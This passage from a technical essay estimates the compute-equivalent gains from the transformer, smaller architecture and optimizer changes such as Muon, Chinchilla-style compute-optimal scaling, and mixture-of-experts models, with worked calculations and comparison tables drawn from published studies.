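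Earlier research is divided on whether architecture changes the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022, that found little difference between architectures. They also cite a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. This agrees with their own result, which came from a different kind of data.

The measured gap between transformers and recurrent networks is probably too small. The settings in the first version include text sequences of just 128 tokens, about a paragraph, and transformers have their clearest advantage on longer texts. A test with thousands of tokens might have favored them more.

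Recent recurrent networks suggest that much of the gap comes from the old LSTM design rather than from recurrence itself. *ParaRNN* (2025) introduced a way to train LSTM-like networks in parallel and scaled them to 7 billion parameters. At about 400 million parameters and 10.5 billion training tokens, or roughly 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a variant of the GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, reached a perplexity of 18.56, against 17.00 for a transformer. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the difference in loss is 0.09. If the transformer curve of Gundlach and colleagues applied to this dataset, the transformer's advantage would be between 2× and 3×.

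On multiple-choice tests, the recurrent networks in *ParaRNN* often beat the transformer, although some of the scores for both were no better than guessing. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) describes another descendant of the LSTM as competitive with transformers. These results show that a figure of several hundred applies only to a comparison with a plain, old LSTM. They can't be used to measure the transformer's advantage when it appeared, because the newer recurrent designs draw on years of research done after 2017.

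### Where the figure of 60× comes from

Gundlach and colleagues describe their 77× estimate for 2017 as slightly above two earlier estimates. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20× to 50×, a range that relies on ensembles. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the other estimate, 60×, to Ho and colleagues. But Epoch AI's summary of the Ho study values the transformer at almost two years of algorithmic progress, which is a gain of about 7× at the study's own rate.

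Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2×, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. They also mention a figure of 61×, but only as an example of how to measure a compute-equivalent gain, and they credit it to Hernandez and Brown.

That example compares the transformer with a 2014 translation system, so it covers three years of progress, during which researchers added attention to recurrent networks and built much better systems. Hernandez and Brown found a 9× efficiency gain when they compared the transformer with Google's 2016 system. Both figures may be correct, but only the 9× figure comes close to isolating what changed in 2017.

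Ho and colleagues added a term to their formula that lets transformers have a lower loss than other models with the same date, number of parameters and amount of data. They fitted the formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, and found that the transformer lowered the reducible loss by 4.6%. The equivalent gain rises slightly with the compute budget, from 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2× at 10^25.

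This formula applies the same percentage reduction at every scale, so it cannot capture a gap that widens as strongly as the one in the scaling experiments. The researchers also did not control for how much text each model could use. Their estimate is best read as an average across many published models, some of which were weak examples of their kind. Neither this estimate nor the other two figures independently confirm the 77×.

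### Progress against an old or a new reference

The widening gap is why the mixture-of-experts series that Gundlach and colleagues studied improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but not at all when measured against a dense transformer. A dense transformer is the ordinary kind, in which the whole network processes every token.

The fitted curves give a similar rate. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1× a year for training budgets. At that rate, with their latest exponents, the gap between an LSTM and a transformer widens by 48% a year if the analyst fixes the LSTM's budget and by 73% if the transformer's. Their figure of 63% falls between the two.

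Both comparisons are correct, but they serve different purposes. The LSTM comparison shows how much compute the field has saved by abandoning LSTMs. The other shows developers who already use transformers whether anyone has found a better recipe since. In a count of step changes, all of the growth in the LSTM comparison belongs to one invention, the 2017 transformer. Forethought points out that an analyst who forgets this will mistake the transformer's rising advantage for a steady supply of new algorithms. This part of measured progress would stop if compute budgets stopped growing.

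### How sudden the gain was

The transformer built on earlier work. Researchers had combined attention with recurrent networks since 2014, and by 2016 some were using self-attention for tasks such as reading comprehension. Other translation systems had already replaced recurrence with convolution, which processes neighboring words together and in parallel. The transformer, introduced in 2017, was new in building the whole network around attention, without recurrence or convolution.

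The gain at the time depends on which of these predecessors is the baseline. Because the language data is missing, the last column of the table uses the 1.8× yearly improvement in image recognition up to 2017 instead.

| Reference | Gain | Years of prior trend at 3× a year | Years at 1.8× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single translation models (Vaswani and colleagues) | at least 5× | 1.5 | 2.8 |
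| Average of other language models (Ho and colleagues) | 7.2× | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Google's 2016 translation system (Hernandez and Brown) | 9× | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Plain LSTM at 2017 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 77× | 4.0 | 7.4 |

The first and third rows are the best guide to how sudden the gain was, because they compare the transformer with the strongest systems developers were using, which already had attention. The plain LSTM did not, so the 77× figure includes some of the benefit of attention, which had arrived earlier. But the lower figures come from translation. The LSTMs that researchers used for language modeling were closer to the plain design, so the gain in language modeling may well have exceeded 10×.

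The transformer brought an estimated 5× to 10× gain in training efficiency over the best alternatives of 2017, equal to about two to four years of progress on the prior trend. This counts as a step change if the threshold is two years of progress at the slower rate. If the threshold is 10×, it counts only when the transformer is compared with a plain LSTM.

The gain rose gradually toward 352× over about six years, as developers' budgets grew. At 3× a year, a gain of that size equals 5.3 years of progress. If researchers had first tried the transformer in 2023, after six years of scaling up LSTMs, most of that gain would have arrived at once. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would be obviously superior at today's budgets, so the idea could not have gone undiscovered for long.

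### Adoption

The transformer spread quickly for a change of this kind. The earliest decoder-only language model, now the standard type, in Ho and colleagues' data dates from 2018, the year after the transformer was invented, and GPT-2 followed in 2019. Developers had little reason to wait, since the larger translation model had taken less than four days to train on a single machine and the transformer's inventors published their code. Because adoption took a year or two, the field moved ahead of its earlier trend by less than the table suggests. If a 9× gain takes two years to spread, the field ends up 1.7 years ahead of an earlier trend of 1.8× a year, but no further ahead than a trend of 3× a year would have taken it.

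Developers still use attention, but some no longer use it in every layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and IBM's Granite 4.0, both released in 2025, use attention in a minority of their layers and a fixed-size memory, as in a recurrent network, in the rest. Alibaba kept this hybrid design for Qwen3.5 in 2026. The main attraction is more efficient inference on long texts, because a transformer has to store keys and values for every earlier token, while a recurrent layer's memory stays the same size.

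## Smaller changes to architecture and optimizer: tests that remove them one at a time

Since 2017, developers have replaced most of the parts around the transformer's attention mechanism, and some have begun to replace the optimizer that adjusts its parameters. Researchers have tested many of these changes separately, and nearly all of the efficiency gains are below 2×. Larger claimed gains tend to shrink when researchers tune the older method as carefully as the new one.

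### What the parts do

Normalization rescales the numbers inside a network so that they don't grow or shrink from layer to layer. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their spread, while the newer RMSNorm skips the subtraction. The original transformer normalized after each block of calculations, but current models normalize before each block because this makes deep networks easier to train.

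An activation function maps each number to a new value along a fixed curve. Without one, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The older GeLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero. SwiGLU calculates two sets of numbers from the same input and uses one to scale the other.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs a position encoding. The original design added a pattern of sine waves to each token. Rotary encoding instead turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If the query at position m turns by mθ and the key at position n by nθ, position affects their relevance score only through (m − n)θ, which depends on how far apart the tokens are.

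The learning-rate schedule sets how large the parameter adjustments are at each stage of training. In most schedules, the learning rate starts low, rises during a warm-up and then declines. The optimizer is the rule that calculates the adjustments.

### Removing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version. They tried several learning rates for each resulting model and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

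| Older part | Newer part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Sine-wave position encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| RMSNorm after each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.87× |
| Layer normalization before each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.09× |
| Other common schedules | Cosine-shaped decline | under 1.05× |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | AdamW | 1.67× |

At 3× a year, the largest of these gains equals about seven months of progress.

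Some of these changes probably matter more in a large model. Normalizing after each block makes a tiny network somewhat less efficient to train, but it can make training a deep one fail, which can't be expressed as a multiplier. The figure for SGD, the simplest optimizer, comes from batches of 64 short texts, or about 8,000 tokens per step. The researchers found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD with more than 128 texts per batch, whereas large training runs process millions of tokens per step to keep their chips busy.

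### Why the separate gains do not multiply

If the changes were independent, their gains would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the reverted one. A similar comparison that also includes the switch from an LSTM gives 7.9×, compared with 21.7× from multiplying the separate gains. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the four smaller changes account for nearly all of the error.

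The researchers explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because it doesn't suit the other parts. Someone who swapped each modern part for its Model T equivalent, one at a time, would then overestimate the value of each modern part.

The direction of the error depends on how the test works. Suppose two changes together double efficiency:

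| Relationship between the changes | Adding each to the old model | Removing each from the new model | True combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| They work only as a pair | 1× each, product 1× | 2× each, product 4× | 2× |
| They fix the same fault | 2× each, product 4× | 1× each, product 1× | 2× |

Gundlach and colleagues removed parts from a new model one at a time and multiplied the measured effects. The product was too high, which suggests that the changes depend on each other. Researchers who introduce a new method usually add it to an existing model instead. Multiplying the gains they claim overstates progress when several methods fix the same fault.

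The size of the overlap is uncertain because it depends on how the gains are measured. The 1.33× and 7.9× figures come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When the researchers used individual training runs instead, the combined gain from the four changes was 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and the gain over the LSTM fell to 5.9×.

Weak evidence also suggests that the combined gain grows with scale. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the reverted one. If that difference is real, the gain doubles between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. Training compute takes ten years to grow that much at its recent rate of 5× a year.

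### The same kind of test at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues added components to a simple GPT-2-style model at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and recorded how early it matched the baseline's final loss.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
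| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Product of the separate gains | 3.65× | 1.92× |

The gains overlap very little here. Sanderson and colleagues classify all three changes as "compute-independent", meaning that they help about equally at low and high compute. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which fits poorly with that classification. If the gain kept falling at that pace, it would disappear at little more than 200 million parameters. That is hard to believe, since developers of far larger models use normalization and rotary encoding.

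How the gain was measured may explain some of the fall. The combination lowered the final loss by 0.14 in the smaller model and by 0.26 in the larger one, so its advantage grew by that measure. The reported gain depends only on when a version passes the baseline's final loss, not on how far below it the version finishes. That point comes partway through the version's own run, before it has fully benefited from a declining learning rate.

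Some of the results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Two changes to attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain of at least 1× by the study's definition, but the listed gains are 0.96× and 0.93×. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether these gains shrink with scale or stay constant.

### Optimizers from Adam to Muon

An optimizer starts with the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. SGD moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient, often with some momentum from earlier steps. Adam, which dates from the mid-2010s, keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square, and adjusts the parameter by

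−η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps for a parameter with small but steady gradients about as large as those for a parameter with large gradients. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years.

Most of a transformer's parameters form matrices, but Adam treats each entry separately. Muon, which appeared in 2024 and became known through speed contests, updates each matrix as a whole. Any matrix M of averaged gradients can be written as UΣV^T, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UV^T, which sets every strength to 1. If three directions have strengths of 100, 10 and 1, an ordinary step goes almost entirely in the first direction, while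 Muon moves equally in all three. As *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains, AdamW still updates the parameters that don't suit this treatment, including the input and output layers.

Developers of other optimizers besides Muon have also claimed large improvements over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list ten optimizers with such claims, including eight with a claimed speedup of 2× and one with 3×. They suspected that the baselines were weak. In a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to 2× faster, which matches the speedup claimed for most of the new optimizers.

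They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data and used it to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match each alternative. AdamW never needed more than 1.4 times as much data. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, it needed only about 1.1 times as much to match the best alternatives, and Muon's average score on ten standard tests was no better than AdamW's (67.0% against 67.2%). Their fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

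Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. They tuned each optimizer on a small model and used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. With this method, Muon kept a gain of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead used a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at the largest size fell below 1.1×.

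Wen and colleagues also adjusted the settings for larger models, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. Muon's settings may have been slightly off, and slight errors matter because, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, the difference between a 1.1× and a 1.4× gain is only about 1.2% of the loss. The two studies don't settle whether Muon's advantage shrinks with model size, but neither supports a 2× gain. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, their range of 1.1× to 1.4× equals one to four months of progress.

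Larger experiments favor Muon but do not establish how much compute it saves. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA with up to 72 billion parameters, using budgets of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW at that scale, but test scores were mixed. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon raised the coding average from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the mathematics average from 84.0 to 80.8. The researchers did not convert the gains into compute, and they matched the size of the optimizers' steps instead of tuning each optimizer separately.

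They also found that Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW did worse. Bigger batches let a developer spread each step over more chips, which can shorten a training run considerably but doesn't reduce the number of operations it requires.

On a small setup, Muon can make training slower. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), it beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models after equal training time because Muon's extra calculations took more than half of the run. Better software reduces this extra time. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), a Muon step took 15% longer than an AdamW step for a 760-million-parameter model, while a SOAP step took more than twice as long.

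Moonshot AI, the Chinese company whose researchers made the 2× claim, is the best-documented large user of Muon. It trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still gives the Kimi K2 line as its example of Muon in leading models. Many other companies keep their training recipes secret, so Muon could be more common than published evidence suggests.

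### Proposals that never spread

The parts tested so far are mostly ones that developers adopted, so they are more likely to help than a typical proposal. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase. They trained a model with each change using the same settings, in most cases at about the size of their 223-million-parameter baseline. Most changes made no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mainly small changes such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, and methods originally developed in the same codebase.

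Narang and colleagues checked whether coding errors or poor tuning could explain the disappointing results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and cut its loss from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.18. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the original software or task.

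Their results also allow a rough estimate of the gains. Training the ordinary transformer for eight times as many steps lowered its loss by 0.34, or about 0.11 per doubling. SwiGLU lowered the final loss by 0.05, which is equivalent to using about 1.3× the compute. The best result, from a mixture-of-experts model, is equivalent to about 1.6×. Both figures may be a little low, since later steps reduce the loss more slowly than earlier ones.

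Newer proposals did no better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 of them in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They repeated the baseline run three times to measure how much scores vary by chance, and set a stricter threshold because one of 19 useless changes can easily look good by luck. Two proposals clearly helped and five clearly hurt. One of the two that helped, which normalizes after some of the blocks, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

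Seven other changes, including the second success, completed training at the larger size and beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Their ranking was largely unrelated to their ranking at 1.2 billion parameters. Small experiments may therefore be more useful for finding changes that help than for picking the best one.

None of these dozens of proposals looked like a step change, but the tests could have missed a method that helps only at much larger scale. Hyper-connections, which add extra channels between layers, were among the five that clearly hurt, but their inventors reported a benefit in a far larger model. Zhao and colleagues could test only a simplified version because their shared code did not support the full design.

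## Scaling recipes: how to divide a budget between model size and data

With a fixed training budget, a developer who trains a larger model has to train it on less text. Between 2020 and 2022, the developers of the largest language models made them too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Correcting this reduced the compute they needed by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3, a larger saving than most changes to the transformer's parts or the optimizer have produced.

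### Finding the best split

The calculation starts from the scaling law for loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the penalty for a small model and the third is the penalty for too little text. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer who chooses the number of parameters N has also chosen the number of tokens, D = C/(6N). Substituting this gives a loss that depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

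As N grows, the model-size penalty shrinks and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger reduces the model-size penalty by exactly as much as the lost text raises the data penalty. Solving for N and D gives the best split:

N* = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N* and D* grow as the square root of the budget, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale.

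### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave developers their first influential rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data," because they found that for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as only C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the budget should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text.

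Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. In all three estimates, the best model size grew as the compute budget raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50, so a budget ten times larger should go to a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text.

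They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of dividing the budget differently. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data. Its training text was over four times as large, so it was more likely to include some of the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered this less of a problem.

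### A worked example: GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, provide corrected constants for the loss formula:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For GPT-3, the model-size penalty is 0.059 and the data penalty is 0.132, so the predicted loss is 2.009. More than two-thirds of the reducible loss comes from a shortage of text. The cheapest way to reach the same loss follows in three steps:

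1. The two penalties must still add up to 0.191. At the best split, 0.3478 times the model-size penalty equals 0.3658 times the data penalty, so the penalties are 0.098 and 0.093.
2. A model-size penalty of 0.098 corresponds to about 41 billion parameters, and a data penalty of 0.093 to about 777 billion tokens.
3. Training that model takes 6 × 41 billion × 777 billion, or about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

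The compute-equivalent gain is 3.15/1.9, or about 1.6×, which equals five months of progress at a rate of 3× a year. GPT-3 was trained on less than a tenth of the best number of tokens per parameter, but it wasted only a modest amount of compute because the loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and data.

The result depends heavily on the constants. The ones Hoffmann and colleagues originally printed give a gain of 3.0× for the same model. Besiroglu and colleagues read 240 training results off a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the printed constants were rounded too coarsely. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the corrected fit agrees with the 20 that Chinchilla actually had.

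Other work supports the general rule but not an exact, universal ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds under various changes to the original analysis. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which the best ratio had fewer tokens per parameter when the data was better, and *Skaling* (2026) introduced a different loss formula that predicted more accurately in most tests.

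### Why Kaplan's rule was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues had first measured an exponent of 0.88 for model size, which they lowered to 0.73 after adjusting for batch size. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, came close to the unadjusted figure using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They then changed the method step by step, on two collections of web text:

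| Method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the final layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction for every possible token. Leaving this layer out of the count understated compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest.

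The warm-up also distorted the results, because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was too long for the small ones. They needed extra text to get past it, so the best amount of text looked too high at small budgets and seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. Batches of half a million tokens were too large for the small models too, because their best runs ended after only a few hundred parameter updates.

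Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the error by Kaplan's group to its failure to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that this explains little of the error, since matching the schedule lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. They obtained their final result of about 0.50 with a constant learning rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the error to extrapolation from unfinished runs.

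*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a simpler explanation. Kaplan's group did not count embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a tiny model. When Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's experiments from the Chinchilla formula and left these parameters out of the count, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.74 when embeddings were not counted and 0.49 when they were. This accounts for the published 0.73, but explaining the original 0.88 also requires the warm-up error.

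Nearly all of these errors affect small models most. A long warm-up or a missing layer hardly matters in a model with 100 billion parameters. But Kaplan's group fitted a trend to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, many of them far smaller, and developers extended it to models over 100 times as large.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scale, where the predicted loss fell below what such a slowly growing dataset should allow. They expected the laws to fail at or before roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP was within that margin.

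### Why the cost of the error grows

Under Kaplan's rule, the amount of training text grows so slowly with the compute budget C that the part of the loss due to limited data falls only as C^(−0.10). With the best split, the whole reducible loss falls as C^(−0.18), so the gap between Kaplan's rule and the best split widens as budgets grow. The table applies the corrected loss formula to Kaplan's rule as Gundlach and colleagues state it, N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73.

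| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Best split | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.9 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.1× |
| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 9 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 2.2× |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 96 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 7.7× |

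The last figure may be too low because the formula may underestimate loss when there are very few tokens per parameter. Kaplan's rule at 10^24 FLOP gives only about 0.1 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude five runs with fewer than 0.4 because their losses were much higher than the formula predicted.

The table also suggests why nobody corrected the rule sooner. At 10^20 FLOP, a gain of 1.1× would have been easy to overlook. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the mistake lasted because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

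### How large the step was

Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to Chinchilla scaling cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, rising to 4 at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI equates the switch to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues took the lowest loss that Kaplan's formula predicts for a given compute budget, then calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under Chinchilla's formula. Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas were fitted to different text, so some of the estimated saving may not come from the change in how the budget is split between model size and data.

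Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by using one loss formula for both splits. They find a 3.7× gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's budget in 2023. But they used Hoffmann's rounded constants. The corrected constants give about 2.3×, or nine months of progress at 3× a year.

Both estimates assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but Gundlach and colleagues caution that it is unclear which recipe many developers used. Porian and colleagues say the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and Ho and colleagues consider GPT-3 and PaLM close to what the rule recommends. But applied exactly as Gundlach and colleagues write it, the rule would have given GPT-3 about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens. Most developers of large models instead kept the training data near 300 billion tokens and made the models bigger.

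The actual sizes of these models allow a more direct estimate. The last column shows how much more compute training each model took than the best split between model size and data would need for the same predicted loss.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Excess compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0× |
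| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 3.0× |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 1.7× |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0× |

If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a saving of 1.6× to 3.0× equals 5 to 12 months of progress. The gain looks bigger with Chinchilla's budget as the baseline. To match Chinchilla's predicted loss with only 300 billion tokens, a developer would need a model with about 2.2 trillion parameters and 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute. That equals 1.7 years of progress at the same rate, still short of a threshold of 10× or two years.

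### A correction that can happen only once

The switch to Chinchilla scaling was sudden because it required no new invention. Developers could keep their software and chips and change only the model size and the amount of training data for their next run, provided they could collect enough text. By 2023, Meta was training its smallest LLaMA model on 143 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

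Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU in March 2022, above the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023. But Gopher's 60.0% was already above their forecast of 57.1% for June 2022, so Chinchilla's better split between model size and data explains only part of why scores beat the forecasts.

Unlike a new architecture, this step only recovered compute that developers had been wasting. Once a developer uses the best split, there is nothing more to gain from this source. Developers could be making similar mistakes in other settings, but correcting one would cause a large jump at the frontier only if the mistake got worse with scale. Most of the errors that Porian and colleagues corrected mattered less at larger scales. Fixing the warm-up and batch size lowered the loss considerably at small budgets and hardly at all at larger ones.

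A scaling error that grows with compute also becomes easier to notice. If developers had followed Kaplan's rule literally up to 10^26 FLOP, correcting it would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 39. They would have been training a model with 34 trillion parameters on less than 500 billion tokens, and anyone who tried a smaller model with more text would have seen better results.

### Training beyond the Chinchilla ratio

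Chinchilla scaling minimizes the cost of training alone. To make answers cheaper, developers now overtrain many small models, using far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives examples from Meta, and the corrected formula shows how much extra training compute they took:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Excess training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
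| LLaMA-1 7B | 1 trillion | 143 | 1.4× |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 286 | 1.9× |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 5.5× |

The figure for Llama 3 is a rough extrapolation, since the Chinchilla experiments used at most about 500 billion tokens. (All of these calculations are for dense transformers, and mixture-of-experts models follow different scaling laws.)

According to the formula, a model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens would match Llama 3 8B with less than a fifth of the training compute. But processing a token takes about 2N operations, so the larger model would need over four times as much compute per token when used. Llama 3 8B makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 11 trillion tokens in use. A popular model can reach that total, but a research prototype probably never will.

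Llama 3 8B divides its budget less efficiently than GPT-3 when judged by training compute alone, even though Meta chose that split deliberately. Statistical studies that compare published models by training compute therefore underestimate progress in training methods if they include many small, overtrained models and don't adjust for the split.

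## Mixture of experts: comparisons at equal training compute

A mixture of experts uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, so it can have far more parameters than a dense transformer for the same compute per token. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain range from under 2× to more than 20×. The best-controlled recent comparison suggests a gain of about 5× to 7× for very sparse models, which use only a few percent of their parameters on each token. Developers took about eight years to reach that level.

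### How a router saves operations

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which its developers describe in detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), works in four steps:

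1. The router gives each of a layer's 256 experts a score between 0 and 1 for the current token.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each chosen score by their sum to get weights. If there were only two chosen experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.
4. The layer adds up the weighted outputs of the chosen experts, along with the output of one shared expert that processes every token.

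Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, which then get most of the training. DeepSeek prevents this by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the software lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

The layer stores 257 experts of 44 million parameters each, or 11.3 billion in total. Because of the router, only nine of them process each token. Those nine have 396 million parameters, exactly as many as the ordinary feed-forward block in each of the model's first three layers.

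| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, in 58 layers | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| Everything else | 15 billion | 14 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | 37 billion |

Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much. The efficiency gain is at most 18-fold, because the dense model would presumably perform better. The exact gain depends on the size of the dense model that would perform equally well, which is somewhere between 37 billion and 671 billion parameters.

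### Why the estimates differ

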